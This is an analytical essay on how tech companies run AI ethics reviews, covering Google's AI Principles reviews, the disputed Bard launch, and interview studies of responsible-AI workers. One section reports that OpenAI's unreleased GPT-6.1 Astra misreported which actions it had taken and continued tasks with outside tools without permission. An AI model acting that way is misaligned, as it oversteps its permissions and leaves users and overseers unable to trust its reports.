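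Google had faced a similar problem with text-to-speech and allowed the technology in its products but refused to open-source the models. Microsoft offered the technology to customers but screened them. Screening lets more people build useful products, such as a synthetic voice for a patient losing the ability to speak, but each approval could be a mistake. The consent rule is stricter than the one for Google's celebrity tool, which recognizes famous people unless they object.

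Reviewers seem to set conditions much more often than they refuse approval. Google reported that most of its 2022 reviews ended in approval, provided the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

One early example is Cloud AI Hub, a library where organizations can share AI models and other components. Most of the content would come from outside Google, and the company could not easily check all of it against the AI Principles. According to Google's 2019 report, the team designed the library so that users could help assess models for usefulness and bias, wrote special terms of service, and promised to remove harmful content. Google then launched the library. The reviewers had approved a set of rules without seeing most of the models, so the protection depended on users noticing problems and Google acting on them.

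Another early review changed research on visual speech recognition, or lip reading. Google modified the work to "clearly outline assistive benefits" and the model's limitations, which it thought would minimize misuse. A clear description helps honest users but does little to stop someone who wants to read lips in surveillance footage. Any real protection came from the model's limitations, which later research could remove.

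Google Translate used to give only one translation of a gender-neutral word and tended to choose the masculine form for "doctor" and the feminine form for "nurse." It now gives both forms for some words and languages. Google listed this change among its examples of reviewed projects but did not explain what the reviewers contributed, so the engineers may have planned it anyway.

### The 2024 support request

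A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes a case that Google's reviewers may have missed. In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google Cloud's customer support for help making Gemini, Google's AI model, identify drones, armored vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, according to internal documents described in The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

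In a complaint filed in August 2025, a former Google employee alleged that the company's help with the request breached its pledges on weapons and surveillance, which were still in force in 2024. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as an IDF contractor. The request also went to a Google employee who, according to the complaint, worked on the IDF's account. The former employee also argued that Google had misled investors and regulators, because it had included its AI policies in federal filings.

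Google denied breaking its principles. A spokesperson said that staff had answered "a general use question" with standard help desk information and had given no further technical assistance. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which Google considered too little for any meaningful use.

The Washington Post reported that a Google service that tracks objects in video is free for the first 1,000 minutes and costs 15 cents for each further minute. At that price, $200 would buy about 22 hours in addition to the free 17. This is only a rough guide, since the request concerned Gemini, which may have cost more or less. A total of 39 hours is very little for an army's daily operations, but it could be plenty for a trial. The pledge on weapons also had no minimum amount of use, although Google had promised to consider scale when deciding what technology to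 make available.

The allegations also have gaps. The complaint links the request to Israel's operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence. The customer eventually reported that the problem had resolved itself, so Google's suggestions may have made no difference. Neither the IDF nor CloudEx responded to requests for comment, and the SEC declined to comment. Anyone can file an SEC complaint, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation. The Jerusalem Post's coverage relied on The Washington Post's reporting.

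The public evidence doesn't show whether Google's AI Principles reviewers ever saw the request. Cloud's two committees assessed products in development and early deals for custom work, and a support question about an existing product doesn't clearly belong to either. Any employee could ask for a review, but a support worker may have seen only a routine software bug. Someone may also have consulted a reviewer, who agreed with Google's later view that the help was too general to matter.

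The complainant, many of whose own projects had gone through Google's ethics review, called the process "robust" but said that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true." The praise carries some weight because someone accusing Google of a double standard has little reason to flatter its reviewers. But it is also part of the accusation, which depends on Google having applied a higher standard elsewhere. The remark doesn't make clear whether the complainant thought reviewers had made a bad decision or never had the chance to make one.

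### Other work that may have escaped review

Google's first 100 or so reviews, announced in December 2018, did not include Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Business Insider reported the omission and said that Google had not immediately explained it. Dragonfly raised obvious human rights questions because it would hide information from its users. Google had announced no plans to release it, but the company also reviewed ideas and research papers long before any launch. Google might have argued that a search engine was not mainly an AI project.

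Companies sometimes learn about a harmful use from the press. In August 2025, Microsoft opened an inquiry after The Guardian reported that someone was using its cloud services to store phone-call data from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The next month, Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense from some of its services, according to The Washington Post. The company was enforcing its terms of service, and there is no sign that its AI reviewers had approved the use. But the case shows why reviewing a product's intended purpose is not enough when customers can use it to store or analyze almost anything.

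A company may have given up the power to respond in this way. Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel in 2021, known as Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Reviewers need to raise objections before such a contract is signed, because Google might later have to choose between its AI principles and its legal obligations. It is not publicly known whether this contract covered the account in the 2024 support request.

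### Why known refusals do not give a refusal rate

A refusal rate is a simple fraction:

refusal rate = projects refused ÷ projects reviewed

Google's rough review counts do not separate refusals from approvals, but it said that most reviews in 2022 ended in approval with suggestions. If the central team did about 250 reviews that year, at least 126 ended this way. The other 124 could all have been refusals or all approvals without conditions, so the refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 50%. Google's statement may also apply only to fairness consultations, since it appeared in a paragraph about them.

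The number of publicly known refusals does not show how often a company's reviews stop projects. In a hypothetical example, two companies each review 500 projects. One refuses five and announces all of them, while the other refuses 50 and announces only five. Outsiders would count five refusals at each company.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one refusal. Google's decision on facial recognition could count once, or once for every customer who had asked for the technology. It was a delay more than a permanent ban, and it led to a product for media companies. Under the credit-scoring policy, salespeople should stop proposing such deals once they know that the committee will reject them. Refusals then fall because the policy is working, but an outsider might think that the reviewers had become more lenient.

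The known cases are not a random sample either, because somebody chose to reveal each of them.

| Decision | When | How outsiders learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Google does not offer general-purpose facial recognition | 2018 | Google announced it in December 2018 |
| IBM declines to build fever and mask detection | Early in the pandemic | Montgomery told Reuters in 2021 |
| Google holds back new emotion-reading services | 2020 | Gennai told Reuters in 2021 |
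| Google Cloud refuses a credit-scoring deal | October 2020 | Frey told Reuters in 2021 |
| Google leaves the drone-swarm contest | February 2026 | Bloomberg reported it in April 2026 from records and unnamed people |

Company officials revealed the first four examples, all of which make their companies look careful. Three appeared in a single article while European and American lawmakers were drafting AI rules. The companies told Reuters they welcomed regulation but wanted it to be flexible. Examples of responsible refusals would have supported that position, though the stories may still be true.

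Companies also have reasons to keep refusals secret. A client may not want competitors to know what it asked for, and a rejected idea may reveal a company's plans. Rights activists told Reuters that competitive pressure limits how open ethics committees can be. A company that hopes for more government contracts may prefer not to tell the government that its project was unethical. Google officially gave staffing as its reason for leaving the drone contest, so the case counts as an ethical refusal only if ethics was the real reason.

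Employees could fill some of these gaps, but they may fear retaliation or legal trouble. Breese reported in November 2026 that Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer who had challenged the company over Gaza, helped force it to reverse course on gagging former staff. If more former employees feel free to talk, outsiders may hear about refusals Google never announced and projects reviewers approved over someone's objections. Those accounts will be selective too, since people who left unhappy have more reason to come forward than people who thought the process worked.

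## Can the reviewers stop a launch?

In the best-documented attempt by reviewers to block a product, they failed to stop Google from releasing its chatbot Bard in March 2023. The New York Times and Bloomberg investigated within weeks, and Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team, answered both on the record. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints the Times report, which is based on accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints the Bloomberg report, which is based on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Both reports also drew on internal documents.

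### From "code red" to release

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people told The New York Times. In 2022, the ATRC put testing LaMDA ahead of releasing it quickly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google's senior leaders became willing to take more risk, and by December they had declared a competitive "code red." According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, the leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment."

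After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met members of the ATRC, the council that decided the hardest review cases. He told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track AI projects. Gennai attended and later described the meeting to her staff, in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. In her retelling, Walker told the executives "This is the company priority," asked about their concerns, and said "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

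Gennai also called a meeting of her own team in December and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories before release. A product still had to reach 100% in child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that the team might not have to insist on 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

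Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the score, so it is unclear how much this would have loosened the test. Suppose the score was the average pass rate across ten equally weighted groups of users. A product averaging 99% would have to score at least 90% for every group, while one averaging 85% could score zero for one group, because nine perfect scores and a zero average 90%. If the score instead measured how much of a checklist the team had completed, a lower score might mean only that some paperwork was unfinished.

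Gennai's stated reason for a lower pass mark was the pace of releases, and nothing in the report suggests that Google had learned that bias did less harm than it had thought. A lower mark can still be reasonable for a small trial, and the 99% figure may have been arbitrary. It is unclear whether the company adopted the lower figure or what Bard scored.

Google announced Bard in February 2023 and asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar." Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. An employee wrote "please do not launch" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers contradicted themselves or were plainly wrong.

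Gennai's team had already documented broader concerns about chatbots, including false information, users' emotional attachment, and mass harassment online. In March, two of her reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking its release, two people familiar with the process told The New York Times. Gennai then changed the document. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

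### Two accounts of one document

The insiders and Gennai describe her part differently.

| | Unnamed insiders | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' advice | Bard was not ready and could cause harm, so Google should block the release | Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' role to say whether to proceed |
| Her changes to the evaluation | She removed the recommendation and downplayed the severity of the risks | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks and harms |
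| The decision | She overruled the evaluation | She escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch |

Gennai gave a similar account of the escalation in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023). She told Bloomberg that the leaders had set further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers as conditions. Google told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the reviewers may have helped narrow the launch, though they couldn't prevent it.

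Much of this is consistent, since someone can add new risks to a list while lowering the severity of those already on it, and can remove a recommendation before passing the rest of the document upward. In her published statements, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation, and her remark about the reviewers' role reads like a reason for doing so. The remaining disputes are whether she made the risks look smaller and whether the leaders who approved the launch knew that two reviewers had advised against it.

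The document's edit history would settle the first point, and the version the leaders received, along with any notes from their meeting, would probably settle the second. It would also help to know when Google decided that reviewers should not give a verdict on experiments. If the rule existed before the two reviewers started work, Gennai was correcting a procedural mistake, but a rule made after they had reached their conclusion looks much more like a way to bypass them.

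Gennai's description of the leaders fits the ATRC, although neither investigation identifies them as the ATRC. If they were the ATRC, she escalated the case to the council that Walker had told to fall in line.

The evidence for pressure from above is stronger than the evidence that Gennai misrepresented the risks. A recording supports the claim of pressure, though it captures Gennai's summary rather than Walker's own words. The claim that she misrepresented the risks rests on people familiar with the process, who may be the same people in both investigations and may have sided with the reviewers, while Gennai had her own reputation to protect.

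Even on Gennai's account, the two reviewers could not stop Bard's launch. They could list what might go wrong, but others would decide whether to launch. Google's one-page summary of the process had said that reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. Calling Bard an "experiment" was apparently enough to take that decision away from them, although members of the public were about to use it.

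### Was review compulsory?

The reviewers examined Bard, but two employees told Bloomberg in April 2023 that ethics reviews of Google's products and features were "almost entirely voluntary." The exceptions were reviews of research papers and the Cloud division's reviews of customer deals and new products. Gennai's team also ran a mandatory "sensitive topics" review of AI research in areas such as biometrics, identity features and children.

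Google gave a very different picture in its report for 2023, saying that it conducts AI Principles reviews "for all generative AI projects." Both statements could be accurate, because the employees were talking in the spring about AI products in general, while Google was describing generative AI at the end of the year. For example, a new video-ranking system might still have gone unreviewed in December without making Google's statement false.

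Practice probably changed during the year, since reviews more than doubled and most concerned generative AI. But Google did not say when review became compulsory for generative AI, or whether "all" included small features and limited experiments.

A 2021 ATRC rule complicates this, because it required a full AI Principles review before any large language model could launch, and Bard ran on such a model. The two employees may not have known of the requirement, or Google may have stopped applying it consistently. A list of the year's launches with the date of each review would answer the question, but Google has not published one.

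The dispute matters less for Bard than it first appears, because Bard was reviewed and launched anyway. A company can make reviews mandatory without making teams follow their findings. In 2023, Google described its reviews as offering "tailored guidance" and wrote that teams "may" address the problems with filters or further work on the model, but it did not say what happened to a team that chose not to.

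Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also had compulsory guidelines, but five current and former employees told The New York Times that product teams did not consistently follow them. About ten months before Bard's launch, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft released the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and had made it more accurate by linking it to search results.

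### How OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar."

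These two faults are especially awkward together. A user could forgive an agent for deleting too much while tidying a folder if it reported the deletions. If it also gives a false report, the user may not find out until they need the files.

OpenAI tested the model against safety standards, which are much narrower than principles such as "be socially beneficial." Its safety staff could also compare the model with one already on sale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a new version does worse than its predecessor on tests like this, an executive can still release it but will find it hard to argue that nothing is wrong. The Bard reviewers seem to have had only their own judgment that the chatbot was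 not ready.

However, a written standard does not always lead to a refusal. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had cybersecurity abilities at the "critical" level defined in its rules for dangerous capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company later concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level and released it with stronger protections.

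Several reporters covered the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they all relied on Jain for the reasons. They do not give the test scores or the pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell by how much the model failed. They also do not say who made the decision. Jain's team may have had the authority to block the launch, or it may have persuaded executives who could have released the model anyway.

OpenAI also had less to lose from a delay than Google did in 2023. It had released a strong model only weeks earlier, while Google had no consumer chatbot when it was considering Bard. Caution may also have been good publicity. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when the industry faced pressure over safety. This doesn't mean the tests were a pretext, but the case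 is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead.

### What a real veto needs

Compulsory review is the easiest condition to state. Whether a product needs review must depend on what it does and who can use it, because a product team can change a label. A rule covering "every AI product that people outside the company can use" would have applied to Bard whether or not Google called it an experiment. The rule must also require a verdict. Otherwise, reviewers may only be able to add to a list of risks, as happened with Bard.

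Reviewers also need control of a step in the release, so that an executive who wants to proceed without their approval has to override them openly. OpenAI describes something close to this at an earlier stage, a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees may use a new model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also lists alignment tests at that stage. A block there is especially useful because fewer people have made plans around the model.

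Controlling a release step gives reviewers little power if somebody can lower the standard when a product is about to fail. Gennai's suggestion about fairness scores shows how easily this can happen, and OpenAI could do the same with its alignment tests. A company can make this harder by setting the pass mark before testing begins and requiring a written reason for any change.

The third condition, a recorded dissent, would have made the most difference to the argument over Bard. Gennai could have left the two reviewers' recommendation in place and added a page explaining why she disagreed, including any assumptions she thought were wrong. The senior leaders would then have seen both views. This takes very little effort and doesn't require giving reviewers more power. Companies may resist it because a written warning can become evidence in a lawsuit, and reviewers who expect a court to read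 their work may start objecting to everything.

Finally, the targets and reputation of the person who decides should not depend on the product's release. According to Gennai, the group that approved Bard included leaders from product and business. But separation from the product would not have been enough. Walker was a lawyer who ran no product team, yet he told the ATRC about the chief executive's priorities. Anyone whose job depends on the chief executive will find it hard to refuse a launch that the chief executive wants. A company could have the decider report to the board and require the board's consent to dismiss them, but directors also want the company to succeed.

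Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions. His argument is strongest for models that could do great damage to people who never agreed to use them. It is much less convincing for the hundreds of ordinary features that Google and Microsoft review each year, which no outside body could examine in the same detail.

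### The case for leaving it to executives

Reviewers tend to be blamed when a product they approved does harm, but hardly anyone blames them for blocking a product that might have done good. They therefore have reason to be too cautious. Executives have the opposite incentive, but they know more, including what customers need and what competitors already offer. They also answer for the result to the board, regulators and the public. Two reviewers who could block a product on their own would carry much less of that responsibility.

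Some Google employees thought the company had been too slow. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, engineers struggled to get access to Google's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbot, saw "some positive changes" from the new urgency. Others argued that releasing technology early improves it faster because users report its faults. Some believed that Google had tested its new products enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

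If that last belief was correct, blocking Bard might have protected few people, since anyone who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT. But every company in a race can use this reasoning to justify a launch. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. Some faults, such as a wrong date in an answer, are easy to fix later, but bad advice to a scuba diver may injure someone before the company corrects it.

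A company also learns most from an early release when the first group of users is small and staff can withdraw the product quickly. That is a good argument for a limited trial, which Google says it ran. But someone must have the authority to end the trial, so the question of a veto comes up again after launch.

Executives may therefore have a good claim to the final decision, particularly when the possible harm is modest and reversible. That claim is weaker if they don't know what their reviewers recommended. An executive who reads "do not launch," disagrees and signs a written explanation has taken responsibility for the risk. If the insiders' account of Bard is right, Google's leaders may have approved the launch without seeing their reviewers' advice against it.

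## What do people who do this work say about it?

The two reviewers who advised against releasing Bard could not stop the launch, and interviews with people in similar jobs suggest that reviewers usually lack that power. Five studies published between 2021 and 2024 draw on 110 interviews. Most of the interviewees worked on AI ethics, which could mean reviewing products, building fairness tests or training colleagues, so they are a broader group than assurance teams. The researchers do not name the interviewees' employers.

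### What practitioners hoped for in 2020

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people whose jobs included responsible AI projects. Responsible AI is the industry's usual term for work on fairness, accountability and the prevention of harm. The researchers concentrated on major companies that develop or use AI, and sorted the practices interviewees described by how often each came up and whether it existed yet.

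Interviewees most often described companies that lacked accountability, where managers traded fairness against performance without good information and decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. Some had company-wide frameworks or looked for problems early, but these practices had not spread. Interviewees hoped that companies would one day count effects on society among their business results.

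The researchers took their early findings to a workshop at a large machine learning conference. The workshop's first recommendation was to "create veto ability across levels" of a company, presumably so that specialists and middle managers could stop a project, as executives can. Later interviews suggest that few technology companies have done this.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, developers found biases "by happenstance," and some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Studies from 2023 onward more often describe dedicated jobs, in-house procedures for fairness testing, and compulsory checklists. But in more than 120 of the studies, spread over the whole period, companies gave this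 work a lower priority than developing and releasing AI.

Some of the apparent progress may reflect a change in whom researchers could interview. In 2019 hardly anyone had "responsible AI" in a job title, so researchers who later recruited people by title would naturally hear about more formal procedures. One study in the review, by Vaast, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift toward treating AI ethics as important. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, which gave them good access to the subject but also an employer with a stake in it.

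### Persuasion in place of authority

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and their coauthors mainly wanted to explain why ethics workers' friendly colleagues so often failed to act. They conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them mainly with current and former AI ethics workers and four with machine learning workers who didn't focus on ethics. The companies had between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

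Product teams usually welcomed the ethics workers, but the workers had no power to require changes and had to persuade each team separately. Dave (the researchers changed all the names) would ask around about whose opinion carried weight on a team, then work out who needed to be there when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, described the etiquette of asking engineers for help: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

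Ali and colleagues call people who do this work "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to establish a new practice inside a company without the authority to require it. They explain why this is needed using a concept from organizational sociology called decoupling, in which a company's policies, its employees' daily work and the results stop matching one another. For example, a company can publish a fairness policy and hire people to run fairness tests, but release the same product it would have released without them.

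Persuasion also produces uneven results. Ethics workers spent more time with teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A careless team could therefore receive less scrutiny than a careful one, when a review should give it more.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticized his company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics or responsible AI team at their company. Six replies are weak evidence, but a review that product managers must request can't work if they don't know whom to ask.

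*Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, reports similar accounts. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, five that sell mainly to businesses and three in social media. One applied scientist, who joined a major product three months before its release, said the company told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

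The same scientist's team later wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product, but the product team considered the function that used them a selling point. After some bargaining, the product team kept the function and accepted the cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Compromises like this frustrated the scientist, who still thought that product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Several other interviewees saw their role as providing information and did not think they had the background to decide what the company should build. So people who lack authority don't always resent it, although they may also lower their expectations to fit the power they have.

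### Who pays for an objection?

Companies reward employees for improving metrics that ethics work rarely improves. Many have a "North Star" metric, the figure that matters most to the business, such as monthly users or revenue. One of Ali's interviewees, James, had interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. The company did not ask for equivalent proof that continuing was safe, so whenever the evidence was uncertain, the decision favored the product.

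Engineers who were willing to help often asked ethics workers for a target. One participant remembered them asking about fairness scores, "Is it 80%? 85%?" Jen Gennai mentioned the same range to her staff before Bard's release. The ethics workers often had no answer, because neither the law nor research provided one.

An ethics worker who delays a launch can hurt colleagues' results and therefore their chances of promotion. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a nonprofit, said that being loud about slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do." Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. If a serious fault had appeared close to a launch, he would have been the one to find it and might have had to become a whistleblower without protection.

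Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to bear a risk that formal procedures could absorb. Without a required review, asking an awkward question looks like a personal choice to cause trouble. Requiring one spreads responsibility, because the reviewer who asks is following the rules.

The burden of this work falls unequally. Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that the people most invested in it often belonged to groups that face discrimination. She felt she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, but she also had to stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Several interviewees cited as a warning the case of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

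Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, heard about the same pattern, along with burnout and volunteer work that didn't help people's careers. One interviewee pointed out that an engineer who can't get along with a manager can usually move to a different team, but a responsible AI worker often can't, because the company has only one responsible AI team.

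These accounts show that people felt at risk, but not how often companies punished anyone, because neither group of researchers compared the promotions or dismissals of ethics workers with those of other staff. The accounts may exaggerate the danger if people with bad experiences were keener to talk. They may also understate it, because those with the most to fear may be missing. Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

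### Minimum viable ethics

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer use the term "minimum viable ethics" for the narrow range of ethical work that a company will support because it also serves another business purpose. They adapted it from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that customers can use, which software companies often release first and improve later. Their interviewees made progress by presenting a concern as preparation for regulation, as product quality, or as the response to a crisis.

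Regulation worked best. One interviewee said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Lawyers can name a regulator and a likely fine, while an ethics worker may only be able to describe how someone might plausibly get hurt.

Some practitioners avoid moral disagreement by presenting their work as a way to improve product quality. Kate, in Ali's study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." For some people this was a tactic, but others in *Minimum Viable Ethics* sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked consistently for each user.

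During a crisis, such as an election or a press scandal, ethics workers had more control over products. One engineer built an emergency method for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content, and it became a lasting project. But tools built in a hurry tend to work for only one product, and the extra authority disappears when the crisis ends.

A concern has poor prospects if it poses no legal risk and addressing it doesn't serve the product's main goals. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if there was no near-term legal risk and fixing a problem would hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." When an engineer wanted to promote local content that would help people take part in civic life, the team that owned the product resisted because a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main goals.

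Small groups lose out when a team's goal is to raise an overall accuracy score. Suppose a translation app gets 95% of sentences right for most users but only 40% for speakers of one language, who make up 0.5% of its users. (These numbers are invented.) Raising their accuracy to 95% would transform the app for them but add less than 0.3 percentage points to the overall score, so the team will choose work that raises the score more.

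The quality argument can also lead to a harmful fix. A filter that blocks every sentence naming a minority group will stop many insults but also remove the group from the product. One interviewee described this kind of erasure. In another case, executives wanted less political content of any kind because they thought users would find the platform more entertaining. An integrity team, which works on problems such as misinformation, objected that some of the content was socially valuable.

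### Arguments that win money

Wang, Datta and Dickerson asked what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in fields such as finance, healthcare, entertainment and manufacturing. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. Datta and Dickerson worked for Arthur, a company in the responsible AI business, and Wang began the research as an intern there.

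All 16 practitioners mentioned fear of bad publicity. Six kept examples of other companies' failures ready for meetings. Such examples are useful because they show that a harm is possible without accusing anyone in the room. Some companies feared even weak lawsuits, since a court could order them to hand over internal documents.

But the same fear can make a company hide good work. One interviewee's employer was working on responsible AI but avoided any visible change because it feared journalists would criticize the attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore want reporters to distinguish an honest effort that fell short from an empty promise, which is hard for an outsider to do.

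Interviewees also argued that responsible AI could distinguish a company from its rivals, especially a smaller one that couldn't afford the computing power to compete on generative AI. But one pointed out that a company can look responsible without doing much, because nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough.

Successful pitches often combined a number with a story about a particular user. Others appealed to something the listener already wanted. One practitioner told a team eager for data that if it explained its system more clearly, people would talk more and the team would collect more data. The team may well have agreed, but winning support for one principle this way can weaken another, and a privacy reviewer might not like the extra data collection.

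One ethics team persuaded product teams to postpone a release by a fixed number of weeks and work on fairness during that time. This gave the product teams a firm end date, but no guarantee that the problem would be solved by then. Another practitioner offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they were dealing with ethical concerns, and described the job as "a steering wheel" rather than a gate. That attitude keeps colleagues cooperative, but some products need a review that can stop their release.

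### Does regulation widen the work or narrow it?

Interviewees in all these studies expected regulation to get executives' attention, but they disagreed about what happened next. Three of the 26 people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* complained that compliance had taken over much of their team's work and left too little room for other concerns, such as explaining decisions to users. One said the team now served the business and the regulators instead of the products' users.

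Wang and colleagues found that rules could directly obstruct work on fairness. Some laws restrict collecting the personal data that fairness tests need. One practitioner collected people's pronouns because the company could not collect their gender. Another worried that doing more than the law required might conflict with a future law. A third saw an incentive to do more, since companies that regulate themselves well may avoid stricter rules.

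Many of the people in Ali's study would have welcomed legal standards, partly because individual employees would no longer have to decide what counts as fair. They also worried about crude rules, such as a requirement that every platform collect demographic data.

These positions can be reconciled. A law can bring a team more staff and authority, and whether other work suffers depends mostly on whether the company provides new money for compliance or adds it to the existing team's workload. The three complaints came from people whose employers had apparently done the latter. *Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on studies of privacy to describe a further risk when laws are vague. If a law requires a "fair" system without defining fairness, companies decide what it means first, and courts may later accept the companies' procedures as proof that they complied.

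### The trouble with reviewing early

Practitioners in several studies wanted to review products earlier. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, told Ali's team that most of the anger about delays would disappear if product teams came for review at the start. Instead, teams tended to come after training a model, shortly before releasing it. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had adapted by mainly recommending fixes that teams could make at the last minute, which ruled out collecting better data. Another said product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

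Early review can waste effort on models that never launch. A participant in Wang's study who worked at a large financial company said that thousands of teams there were building models and that 80% of the models were experiments that never reached customers. A short screening at the start, with a full review once a team decides to launch, would waste much less effort.

### Boards that can say no

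Some organizations give the final decision to a committee. Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science (*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2024). Eight worked in industry and the other nine in universities, government and nonprofits. Eight of the 17 belonged to organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms.

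| Field | Can the board stop a project? | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|
| Government | No | Not stated |
| Technology | No | Not yet decided |
| Health | Yes, by majority vote | Number of approvals, and of problems caught before use |
| Health | Yes, if the vote is not unanimous | Not yet decided |
| Health | Yes, its co-chairs decide | Numbers of registered tools and reviews, and the results of reviews |
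| Health | No | Not stated |
| Finance | Yes, approval needs a consensus | Number of overdue problems |
| Finance | Yes, approval needs a consensus | No public failures |

All five boards with the power to refuse were in health or finance. Banks employed specialists to approve their statistical models before AI ethics became a common concern, so their product teams expect to need permission. The one board at a technology company could only advise. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the accounts from technology workers in the other studies.

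The boards also worked at very different speeds. At one financial company, a low-risk approval could be almost instant, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. At one health organization, the process could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks. A year is long for reviewing a chatbot, but perhaps reasonable for software that advises doctors.

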